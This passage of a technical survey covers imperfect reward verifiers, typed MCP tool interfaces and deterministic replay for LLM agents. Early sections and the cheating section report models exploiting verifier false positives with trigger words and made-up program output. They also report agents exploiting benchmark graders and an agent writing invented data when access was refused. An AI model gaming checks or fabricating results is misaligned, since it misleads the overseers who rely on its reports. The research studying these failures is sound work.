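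Whether accuracy stalls or collapses depends on what else the model writes along with the trigger. Models that learned to begin with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. Every answer now passed, so all the advantages were zero and the arithmetic stopped improving. Models that learned to use "python" wrote something that looked like a Python program instead of a normal solution, then made up its output because they couldn't run it. Training rewarded this until it replaced the arithmetic.

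Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would have given the answers containing a trigger. A positive value means answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. Common triggers led to collapse when this value was negative and usually led to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to die out before they had much effect.

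The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome well. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the true value, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. The researchers then removed the tolerance on one side, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This verifier made strictly fewer mistakes, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo3-7B. A one-sided tolerance probably teaches a model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

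False negatives did much less damage than false positives. In the most extreme test, the verifier marked every right answer written in English as wrong. It rejected almost everything at first, but Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved. A model that learns to avoid false negatives must still give right answers, which it doesn't need to do to exploit false positives.

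A false negative that the model can't avoid is worse. If a verifier fails every answer on one subject, the model learns nothing about that subject. The incomplete package caches described in the previous section fall in between, because a model could avoid the false negatives they cause by using only the packages that the reference patch uses.

Using the perfect verifier in one training step out of ten largely restored normal learning in the runs that had stalled, but preventing the collapse required using it in half the steps. In most cases the models still kept producing the trigger. The faulty verifier then passed everything, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

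Similar failures occur without a planted trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs in which a language model judged answers to maths problems. In five of them, the trained model collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted.

### Weak tests in ordinary training

A weak test suite also produces systematic false positives, but its mistakes may be harder to exploit than a single magic word. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect by training a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on the same 250 MBPP tasks with two different test suites. One set of runs used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 extra tests per task from MBPP+. Zhang registered the main comparison before collecting the data, which rules out choosing a favourable analysis afterwards.

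The weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the extra tests, but the resulting models performed almost equally well. On tasks outside the training set, the models trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to count any difference below 1.5 points as small.

Many of the extra rewards went to bad code. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded answers that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and classified 47.6% (interval 36.4 to 60.5%) as truly wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems such as faulty extra tests, invalid test inputs or time limits.

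The wrong answers apparently did little harm because training didn't make them more common. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, and the share of rewarded answers that were wrong stayed about the same. Each weak test suite accepts different mistakes, so probably no single habit earned rewards across many tasks. When right and wrong answers in a group both passed, they also got the same advantage, so training didn't favor the wrong ones.

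In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing answer, every passing answer was a false positive, so those groups pushed the model in the wrong direction. Even so, false positives didn't measurably increase during training. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps instead of 400 and again found no increase, although the test on one of them could easily have missed a moderate rise. A larger model trained for longer might still learn a pattern that these models didn't.

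Developers can look for weak test suites before training starts. Zhang drew 16 answers per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The 18 worst suites accounted for about half of the false positives, so repairing a small part of a dataset could remove many of them.

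Wrong answer keys are another persistent error, and the trained model's accuracy falls steadily as their number grows. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers replaced correct answers to maths problems with the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

### Corrections and what they need to know

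False negatives are common in maths, where a program usually compares the model's final answer with an answer key. The program may reject "0.5" because the key lists "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to correct for such errors during training. Their backward correction replaces each reward r with

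(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

Suppose 10% of wrong answers pass and 20% of right answers fail. A pass then earns a reward of 1.286 and a failure earns −0.143. On average, a right answer earns 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

The backward correction requires good estimates of both error rates. It also becomes unstable when J is small, because it divides by J. When J is 0.1, it multiplies every difference in reward by ten, including differences that come from random errors.

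The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, ρ⁻. It gives each pass a weight of ρ⁻ and each failure a weight of ρ⁻ − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. A right answer gets an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, which is 0. A wrong answer gets 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8, which is −0.7, or −J. Training makes wrong answers less likely, and right ones become more likely as a result. The false positive rate changes the size of this effect but not its direction.

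Applying GRPO's normalisation after the backward correction would cancel the correction. For example, in a group with two passes and two failures, corrected rewards of 1.286 and −0.143 give advantages of +1 and −1, just as the original rewards do. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after the normalisation step.

The method estimates the false negative rate during training by sending a random sample of the rejected answers to a small language model and counting how many rejections it overturns. This assumes that everything the original checker accepted is right and that the language model's second opinion is reliable. With these estimates, the forward correction raised the average score on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over uncorrected training for the four models tested. Rechecking the rejected answers without the correction helped less in nearly every case.

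Both corrections assume that all right answers have the same chance of being marked wrong, but they still worked in a test that broke this assumption. Right answers were marked wrong 5% of the time in some formats and 45% in others. Training without a correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with a correction raised it to between 31% and 32%.

Both corrections treat all passes alike, so when a model learns a trigger that makes wrong answers pass, those answers get as much credit as right ones. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against such errors. They also report that the forward correction failed on wrong answer keys that matched the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates. In that experiment, only checking and repairing the keys helped.

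### Wrong lessons in memory and cheating by agents

A single random error has little influence in GRPO training, which averages over many groups, but it can mislead an agent that stores notes. In *Lessons from Luck* and *Hippo*, a note from one run was enough to mislead the agents. But a developer can read and delete a note, which is much easier than finding and removing a habit that training has built into a model's parameters.

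Habits can also pass from one model to another. Developers often train a model on records of another model's work, a technique called distillation. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 1.2% of such records contained cheating. Two of the six models trained on them began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Two of eight models trained without the records also learned to cheat, but their real performance only stalled.

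Gupta and Joshi found that 13 leading models exploited weaknesses in the grading programs of a benchmark for tool-using agents at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Better-protected graders lowered the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success on the tasks, so the agents could evidently succeed about as often without cheating.

Rates like these don't show what caused the cheating. A model may have learned it from faulty verdicts in training, from another model's records or from text written by people. Unclear instructions or an unusually easy opportunity to cheat during the test may also have led to it. To test whether faulty verdicts are responsible, researchers would have to train the same model with faulty and with repaired verdicts and compare the results, as Zhang did for short programs. Gupta and Joshi found no training study of this kind for long agent tasks. Most existing experiments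 use maths problems, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so their results may not carry over to the strongest coding agents.

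## Typed interfaces for tools

Agents miss many silent errors because a wrong result has the same form as a right one. A typed interface, which is a tool definition that fixes the form of inputs and outputs so that software can check them, can expose some of these errors. It usually contains a schema, which lists the fields a tool accepts or returns, with the type and allowed values of each.

### What software checks during a call

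Suppose an agent wants papers about flaky tests from 2024, and the search tool has this input schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "topic": { "type": "string" },
    "year": { "type": "integer" }
  },
  "required": ["topic"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Before the tool runs, software checks the request against the schema. If the model sends `{"topic": "flaky tests", "published": 2024}`, the software rejects the call because the schema has no `published` field. This rejection depends on the schema's last property, `additionalProperties`, because JSON Schema, the standard language for such definitions, allows unknown fields by default. When unknown fields are allowed, a tool may silently ignore them, as some of the public research services described earlier do.

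Software can check a tool's output against a schema before the model reads it. If the schema requires a year for every paper and one paper has none, the agent program can report an error instead of passing the incomplete list to the model.

A typed interface can also return errors as data, with separate fields for the cause and a possible next step. In this example, the cause is the unknown field `published` and the next step is to use `year`. Ordinary software can act on such fields without a model. If a service is busy, for instance, the software can wait 30 seconds and repeat the call.

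All these checks cover only the form of a request. If the model enters 2014 instead of 2024 as the year, the request is still valid and the tool returns the wrong papers.

### The rules of the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools. A server offers the tools, and a client, usually part of the agent program, calls them. The current version is 2026-07-28, according to MCP's versions page. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers were downloading MCP's software development kits more than 400 million times a month by the time this version was released.

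| Part of the interface | Rule |
|---|---|
| Input schema | Every tool must have a valid one |
| Output schema | Optional, but if a tool has one, the server must return matching results and the client should check them |
| Structured content | Holds the result as data, which the server should also repeat as text for older clients |
| Error flag | `isError: true` marks a result as a failure |

The specification says that clients "should" check outputs, which marks a recommendation, whereas "must" marks a requirement. A client can therefore follow the protocol without checking any output. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), schemas can now use every keyword in JSON Schema's 2020-12 edition, and structured content can now be any JSON value, such as a plain list.

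MCP has two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request itself was faulty, for example because it named a tool that doesn't exist. The server sends an error code instead of a result, and the client doesn't have to pass it to the model. A tool error means the tool couldn't carry out the request, perhaps because an argument was invalid or another service was down. The server returns a result with an error flag and an explanation, which the client should pass to the model.

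Whether a server reports a failure as a protocol error or a tool execution error can determine whether a model can correct its mistake. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* describes a flight-booking tool that rejects departure dates in the past. If the server returned the rejection as a protocol error, the reason never reached the model. The coding agent Cursor typically sent a date in 2024 and repeated the same call three times. The protocol now classes invalid arguments as tool execution errors. According to Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors*, the protocol's Python SDK automatically checks arguments against the input schema before it runs the tool's code, and returns any mismatch as an error the model can read.

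A schema can require a date in the right format, but the tool's own code has to check that the date is in the future, because that depends on the day of the call.

### A sales query with and without types

Suppose a shop took 1,240 orders in October and an agent asks a sales tool for the month's revenue. The tool reads at most 1,000 rows, adds them up and returns the text "October revenue: 48210.50". Nothing shows that 240 orders are missing, so the agent may well report this as the total for the month. A typed version of the tool could return this instead:

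```json
{
  "outcome": "partial",
  "revenue": 48210.50,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "rows_read": 1000,
  "rows_matched": 1240,
  "data_as_of": "2026-11-02T06:00:00Z",
  "source": "web_shop_orders",
  "next_step": "Call again with start_row = 1001"
}
```

The agent can now detect that the total is incomplete. It calls the tool again, gets €11,904.00 for the other 240 orders and reports a total of €60,114.50. The table compares the two versions of the tool in four situations.

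| What happened | Free text | Typed result |
|---|---|---|
| The tool read every order | October revenue: 60114.50 | `complete`, 1,240 of 1,240 rows |
| It stopped at the row limit | October revenue: 48210.50 | `partial`, 1,000 of 1,240 rows |
| No order matched the query | October revenue: 0 | `empty`, 0 rows |
| The database didn't respond | October revenue: 0 | `failed`, no revenue, cause "database timeout" |

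When a tool returns free text, an agent can't tell a month without sales from a broken database. A typed result distinguishes the two, and in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) the result of a failed query should also carry the error flag. The agent should still check an empty result, since a misspelled product name would also produce one.

Schema validation accepts a wrong number if it has the right type. If the tool returned the revenue in cents, for example, 6011450 would pass. The word `complete` is only as reliable as the code that produces it. A schema can restrict the outcome to four words, but JSON Schema has no way to compare two fields, so a result marked `complete` with 1,000 of 1,240 rows would pass unless the client compared the counts itself. Even matching counts show only that the tool read everything its query matched. If the shop also has a till whose sales are in another database,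 the total is too low, though the agent might notice this from the `source` field.

Some tools already mark partial results. *PrologMCP* (2026) connects agents to the logic programming language Prolog and limits how deep a search can go. When a search reaches the limit, the tool returns the solutions it has found so far, along with `depth_exceeded: true`, so the agent can try again with a higher limit.

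The four outcomes and the extra fields are design advice inferred from how agents fail, and none of the experiments below tests them together. The best indirect support is a controlled comparison by Kaynar and colleagues, in which agents fabricated less than half as often after a plain refusal as after misleading partial data.

### What the error flag leaves out

In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) asked how much ordinary software could learn from a failed MCP call. Mehan caused 21 harmless failures on ten public servers, mostly by calling tools that didn't exist or sending arguments of the wrong type. The table shows how many of the results contained each kind of information.

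| Information in the result | In typed fields | When a reader also interprets the text |
|---|---|---|
| The call failed | 18 | 21 |
| The broad kind of response needed, such as correcting the request | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| What to correct | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when a repeat is safe | 0 | 0 |

Three failures had the typed form of a success, and only the text showed that they had failed. A program that checked only the error flag would have treated them as valid results. When the typed fields included an error code, the code was ambiguous because servers used the same one for unknown tools and invalid arguments.

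MCP has no standard fields for the last four rows. Their absence matters less to a language model, which can read the text, than to the program around it. We can conclude little from the last row because Mehan avoided causing timeouts, overloads or half-finished operations, where being able to repeat a call safely matters most.

A cause code alone may not help a weak model either. Mehan had two small models each choose a response to every failure five times. The better one, Llama 3.2 3B, chose the preferred response in 39 of 105 decisions with a code and 42 without it. When the message named the preferred response, the model chose it in 95 decisions if the message was in JSON and in all 105 if it was in prose, but Mehan points out that this mostly tests whether the model follows an instruction.

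### Error messages that list valid options

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, varied the content of error messages. Two small models played 50 short text-adventure games by writing plans of up to four commands, with four attempts per game. In one game, a model planned to open a chest that was already open. One version of the error message indicated only that the command was not allowed. Another gave the command's text and its position in the plan, and two more also listed up to 12 commands that would have been valid at that point.

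| Error message | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Games won by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| General message | 14 | 8 |
| Position and text of the bad command | 18 | 9 |
| The same with valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same with valid commands, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the list of valid commands. The models won about as many games with labelled fields as with prose, although they needed somewhat fewer attempts. The list probably helped as much as it did in large part because the games took only two steps to win, so a list of 12 commands often came close to giving the answer. A tool can list the allowed values of a filter in the same way, but it can't list every correct patch for a bug.

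*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) reports a similar result for silent errors. The researchers' program looks for results that break a known rule, such as a negative price, and attaches a note that names the rule and lists other tools the agent could use. On ToolMaze, the benchmark from *When Tools Fail*, the notes raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The gain disappeared when the researchers removed the list of tools, while more detail about the fault made no measurable difference, so suggesting what to try next apparently helped these agents more than explaining the fault precisely.

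In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found that the location of an error message also affects how open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters respond to it. After a temporary failure, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases when the error stayed in the tool's output. When the researchers replaced the failed call with a note about it in the user's message, the same five models nearly always responded correctly.

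However, deleting the failed call made Llama 3.3 70B far less likely to stop when an error was impossible to fix. The model correctly stopped in 95% of these cases with the original message, but in only 2% after the researchers deleted the call and added a note with advice. When they kept the call and put the same note after it, the model stopped every time.

Woo and colleagues then built a program that recognises errors from their wording and adds such notes automatically. On ToolMaze, it raised success after loud errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones, but it had no measurable effect on the tasks from Kraishan's study. They also tested a coding agent, using two models, on six tasks in which a data service refused access. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the notes and in seven of 12 without them. In the other five, it wrote a file of invented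 data.

The program gave the correct advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's loud errors. Success was another 17 to 19 points higher when the agent program was given the exact kind of every fault. This suggests that tools should report the kind of error in a typed field, so that other software doesn't have to infer it from the wording. Woo and colleagues also recommend this, but haven't tested it together with their notes. The field should also state whether the call is safe to repeat, since repeating a payment that went through before the connection failed could charge the customer twice.

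### Whether schemas help agents finish tasks

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) compared three ways of presenting the same information about the same tools: prose, a JSON schema, and a schema with detailed messages about invalid calls. An agent built on Qwen2.5 0.5B, a tiny model, worked on eight software tasks with limits of 3 to 12 steps.

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed messages |
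|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the tool's input rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when the tool ran | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid calls that didn't help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Share of tasks solved | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The schema reduced malformed calls by almost a third, but the total number of bad calls barely fell, from 6.86 to 6.75. The model mostly replaced malformed calls with valid ones that achieved nothing. Because it solved no task in any condition, the experiment can't show whether schemas would help a more capable model succeed, or whether detailed messages are useful.

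*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), from the same researchers, is a benchmark of 6,800 simulated tasks with planned faults. They tested simple rule-based programs on it instead of language models. A program that used the schema to repair its calls recovered from about half of the timeouts and interface changes, while one without this ability recovered from none. Yet both completed 25% of the tasks. On the tasks with timeouts, success rose only from 49.9% to 50.2%, so the recovery score is a poor measure of whether an agent completes its tasks.

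A much larger experiment shows that two correct schemas for the same tools can produce very different results. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the interface to one set of tools in up to 32 ways that all allowed the same actions, then tested 11 models on the same 2,748 tasks. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97%.

Merging tools usually did more harm than splitting them. For example, a developer might replace `modify_order` and `cancel_order` with a single tool, `order`, that takes the action as an argument. Merging every tool in a subject area this way lowered success by a median of 19 points across nine open models. Putting the merged tool's arguments inside a nested object lowered each model's success by 19 to 73 points. The success of the two closed models, gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, also varied by 32 points depending on the schema. They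 had more trouble with schemas that presented a large catalogue of tools.

No version of the schema was best for every model, so developers can't assume that a good schema from another project will suit theirs. Liu and colleagues found that a small sample of the intended tasks was enough to rank schemas by difficulty. Training on one version didn't remove the problem, because the models improved only on the kinds of schema they were trained on.

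### What typed interfaces cost

Schemas lengthen the prompt because the model needs tool definitions to call the tools. Typed results can also be longer than plain text. The sales result above uses eight fields to deliver one number, and a client that passes on both the structured data and MCP's text copy sends the result twice. Better error messages can offset some of this added length. In Ray and Goyal's games, models needed fewer retries with labelled fields than with prose, and each retry prompt was about the same length.

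A detailed schema is useful only if it reaches the model intact. Hungerford (2026), in *Measuring tool input schema fidelity*, gave six schemas with advanced features to 24 models. Most combinations worked, but Anthropic's servers rejected a schema that required exactly one of two fields, such as an ID or a name. Moonshot's servers rejected a schema that the same Kimi K3 model followed every time on another company's servers. Google's system dropped some of the allowed values, so Gemini models saw only their display names, and some models returned those names instead of the values the tool expected. Hungerford also found that MCP's Python and TypeScript kits don't fully check 2020-12 schemas unless the developer adds another checker. Keeping schemas simple and testing them with each provider therefore seems sensible, although nobody in these studies measured how much that improves an agent's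 work.

Typed results may also make false content more convincing. An agent, or a person reading its report, might trust a wrong total more when it comes with a time and a source than when it appears in a line of plain text. This is a plausible inference, but none of these experiments compared how often agents believed the same false value in typed and untyped form.

Schemas also fall out of date. If a developer renames `revenue` to `net_revenue` in the tool but not in the output schema, a client that checks outputs will reject the result, and someone will probably fix the schema. A change of meaning is harder to catch. If an update makes the sales tool include sales tax in `revenue` while the schema still describes the figure as excluding it, the results will pass every check even though the totals are too high.

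## Deterministic tools and replay

A typed interface fixes the form of a tool's output, but two identical calls can still return different values. A deterministic tool returns the same output whenever its input and the state it reads are the same. This lets a developer repeat a failed run under the same conditions and work out whether a different result came from the agent or its environment.

### Finding the hidden inputs

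Most tools vary because they read something that isn't among their arguments. This function lists overdue invoices:

```python
def overdue(invoices):
    return [i for i in invoices if i.due < date.today()]
```

The same call can return three invoices today and five tomorrow. If the caller supplies the date, the result depends only on the arguments:

```python
def overdue(invoices, today):
    return [i for i in invoices if i.due < today]
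```

When developers can't turn a hidden input into an argument, they can often hold it fixed.

| What varies | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Give the tool a fixed time | Some of the code may read the real clock anyway |
| Randomness | Fix the seed, the number from which a program generates its random values | Parallel threads may draw the values in a different order |
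| Network | Return stored responses | The responses go out of date |
| Dependencies | Pin each package to an exact version | The pinned versions keep their old bugs |
| Shared state | Start each run in a fresh container | Containers may still compete for the same processor |
| Live search | Search a fixed collection of documents | The collection lacks pages that a live search would find |

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) applies several of these remedies to ten simulated websites. Each of the 1,800 tasks has a seed that determines all the content, such as the messages in an inbox, and the same action in the same state always has the same result.

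Replacing live search takes much more work. To build *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) started with 1,266 hard questions written for the live web. OpenAI's o3 looked for pages that supported the known answers, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking the evidence and filling gaps. The researchers then added distracting pages that Google returned for parts of each question. They ended up with 100,195 documents but only 830 questions, mostly because they could not find, download or confirm the evidence for the rest.

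In return, the researchers could change the search engine and keep everything else the same. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with keyword search and 70.1% with a search engine that matched documents by meaning. On the live web, changes to the pages between runs could have caused part of such a gap.

### Compilers, type checkers and static analysers

Some of a coding agent's tools are nearly deterministic. A compiler translates a program into a form the machine can run, a type checker looks for operations on the wrong type of value, and a static analyser searches for bugs without running the program. These tools read only the code and their settings, so they usually give the same result each time. Their results can change between releases, as *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) points out, so developers should pin their versions. An analyser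 with a time limit may also find fewer bugs on a busy machine.

These tools answer narrow questions. The following function contains the bug behind the 29 February crash:

```python
def renewal_date(start: date) -> date:
    return start.replace(year=start.year + 1)
```

A type checker accepts the function because `replace` returns a date whenever it returns a value. The checker would also accept a version that always returned 1 January, though it would reject one that returned only the year.

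A static analyser could find the crash. Rasheed (2026), in *Static Analysis Under Non-Deterministic Program Assumptions*, explains that a sound analyser reports every instance of the bugs it covers, but some of its reports may be wrong. If a sound analyser for this kind of crash finds nothing, the crash can't happen, provided its assumptions about the program hold. A warning is weaker evidence, because the analyser may also flag code that never fails. Many practical analysers are designed to raise fewer false alarms at the expense of missing some bugs, which makes a clean result less informative.

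None of these tools can determine whether the renewal should fall on 28 February or 1 March unless someone writes that rule down. They still provide information that a test suite doesn't, since static analysis in the 2020 study caught defects that reviews and tests had missed.

### How record and replay works

A developer can't make someone else's web service deterministic, but can record its outputs for replay. Replay means running an agent again with recorded tool outputs in place of live calls.

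Recording requires a program between the agent and its tools that saves every call. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system for restarting long runs from an earlier step, stores the tool's name, arguments, returned value and any error. It also stores a hash of the input, a short code that helps identify identical calls. Each record points to saved versions of the working files from before and after the call, so the system can restore the files without rerunning the commands.

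During replay, the program has to match each new call to a recording. Suppose an agent reads `invoice.py`, edits it and reads it again. The two read calls are identical, but their correct outputs differ, so a program that compares only tool names and arguments may return the old text for both. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) numbers the calls to each tool, so the second read gets the second recorded output.

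This goes wrong if the agent skips the edit in a new run, because its second read then returns a change it never made. *TVCACHE* (2026), a system that stores tool outputs during training, avoids the problem by comparing the whole sequence of earlier calls. Since "read, read" doesn't match "read, edit, read", it would treat the second read as unrecorded.

The developer must also decide what happens when a call has no recorded response. VCR.py, a Python library that stores network responses, can be set to either raise an error or make a live request, according to its manual, *Usage*. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark for planning group holidays, uses a language model to generate the missing output from similar records.

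| Response to an unrecorded call | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop with an error | VCR.py, by default once a recording exists | The run fails even if the call was sensible |
| Make a live call and record it | VCR.py, in its `new_episodes` mode | The run mixes old and new data |
| Run the call in a restored copy of the environment | *TVCACHE* | It works only for tools that can run in such a copy |
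| Generate a plausible output | *GroupTravelBench* | The output may be false |

Even a large set of recordings leaves many gaps. *GroupTravelBench* has more than 250,000 records of real tool calls, but in a comparison of four models, these records covered only 38 to 67% of each model's calls. When generated outputs filled the gaps, the models' scores on a combined measure stayed within 0.55 points of their scores with live services. This is good evidence that the simulation works for comparing models, but individual outputs could still be false. For example, a generated output could list a train that doesn't exist without noticeably changing the average score.

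### Testing a fix against a recorded failure

Replaying every recorded output reproduces a failure but can't show whether a new version of a tool fixes it, because the new version never runs. Chawla and Koul solve this with cut-point replay, in which the developer chooses which steps run live with new code and takes the rest from the recording.

One of their examples is an agent that receives a request to sell about $1,000 worth of shares. Its trading tool reads the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The developer adds a limit to the tool and then tests it:

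1. The model's original decision comes from the recording, so the tool gets exactly the same arguments as before.
2. The new version of the tool runs live on those arguments, in a simulated market.
3. The model's next step also runs live.
4. The test passes if the tool refused the order.

The researchers ran such tests on six recorded failures, including an oversized refund and a deleted production file, and compared them with tests that replayed every output.

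| Version of the tool | Cut-point replay | Replay of every output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Fails 6 of 6 | Fails 6 of 6 |
| With the fix | Passes 6 of 6 | Fails 6 of 6 |
| With the fix and a harmless change | Passes 6 of 6 | Fails 6 of 6 |

Full replay returns the recorded sale whatever the new code would have done, so its verdict has no bearing on the fix.

Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "at least". Cut-point replay detected 51 of them, and full replay detected none. Of the 141 that cut-point replay missed, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The other 31 changed details that the tests were designed to ignore. None of the missed changes let the recorded mistake happen again, but some might allow a slightly different one, because each recording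 covers only one input.

The results show that the method works on small, prepared cases. The researchers wrote the failures, repairs and tests together, and used a fixed program in place of the language model. Twenty full replays gave identical results, but this is little evidence about live steps with a real model, which could vary. Chronicle also has gaps that matter for longer runs. It stops with an error if a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than before, but doesn't detect steps that only change order. It also can't yet reproduce a recorded exception, so it can't fully replay some failures that began with an explicit error.

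### Variation left over from the model

If all the tools are deterministic, any variation between identical runs must come from the model or the agent program. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured this variation with ten simulated tools for email, calendars and similar office work. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs.

Yagubyan compared the runs in pairs. To score the similarity of two tool sequences, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. If one run searches the emails, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the contact lookup, their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. To score the similarity of two calls' arguments, Yagubyan divided the number of values they share by the number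 of distinct values across both calls. Two emails to Alice with different wording share only the address, one of three distinct values, so they score 0.33.

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Similarity of tool sequences | 0.87 |
| Similarity of arguments | 0.69 |
| Pairs with identical final answers | under 5% |

Much of this variation is harmless, as the two emails to Alice show. Similarity of arguments had no clear relationship with success, but agents succeeded in 90.2% of runs where tool sequences were most similar and 61.2% where they were least similar. Hard tasks might cause both inconsistency and failure, so this doesn't show that making an agent more consistent would make it more successful. The models are now old, and they ran at temperature 1, which usually allows more variation than lower settings.

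A deterministic tool always gives the same answer to the same call, but it can't prevent this variation because the model may make different calls. Suppose the agent searches for "budget" in one run and "budget 2026" in another. Repeating either search would return the same emails as before, but the two runs read different emails and may reach different conclusions. In Yagubyan's experiment, 60% of the differences between runs first appeared within two steps.

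Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem either. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, which found that the main cause is the changing load on the server. The server processes requests in batches, and the load affects the batch size, which can affect rounding in the calculations. A temperature of 0 can also make an agent perform worse. In the SWE-bench runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% with one agent program and from 34.4% to 19.2% with another, though it made little difference to Devstral-2.

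Whether an agent counts as repeatable depends on what the developer compares. Chronicle tests a change to the code, whereas the replay harness in *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) repeats unchanged runs and compares their decisions and tool calls. On 50 synthetic data problems, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same recorded decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools for only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended with the decision to quarantine the record, but only one also called a tool to alert a human. In three other cases, GPT-OSS 20B repeated its tool sequence but changed its decision.

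The 84% may be too high, because the program recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's answer. Such figures also depend on the number of runs. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs will all agree 43% of the time.

For routine tasks, a developer can remove the model after the first run. In *Good to Go*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) record an agent's tool calls once and then repeat them with updated times and results. In 100 repetitions of a task, the sequence of calls never changed. However, if the first run has a 95% chance of being right, and the right calls stay the same, the expected number of correct runs out of 100 is still 95, but the runs now succeed or fail together. The system doesn't reuse a first run that contains an error message,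 but a silent error would be repeated every time. The system also can't change the sequence of calls when circumstances change.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes letting runs vary and comparing only the properties that matter to later steps. Two patches could then count as equivalent if they have the same tested behaviour and dependencies, even if their code differs. The paper doesn't test the proposal experimentally, and the proposal depends on someone choosing the right properties in advance.

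### What a fixed environment costs

A recorded response is accurate only for the time it was recorded. If a supplier raises a price from €40 to €55 in June, an agent that replays a response from March will still get €40. A developer needs that old price to reproduce a mistake from March, but it is wrong for an order placed after the increase. VCR.py has a mode that replaces all the old responses, and regularly comparing them with the live service would show when to use it.

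A fixed environment may also reject a valid alternative to the recorded actions. If a recorded agent listed every October order and added up the revenue, a new agent might reasonably ask the database for the sum instead. A strict replay would return an error because it has no recording of this better query. In the study by Ding and colleagues, incomplete package caches caused correct patches to be rejected for a similar reason.

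A deterministic tool can be wrong every time. A sales tool that always leaves out refunds will return the same inflated total however often an agent calls it, and the agreement between results may make the total look more trustworthy than it is.

### Training with simulated and faulty tools

Reinforcement learning may require an enormous number of tool calls, which would be slow and expensive with live services. Developers therefore often train agents with a language model that imitates the tools. *CM2* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach. One such simulator, *GTM* (2025), has 1.5 billion parameters and imitates more than 20,000 tools.

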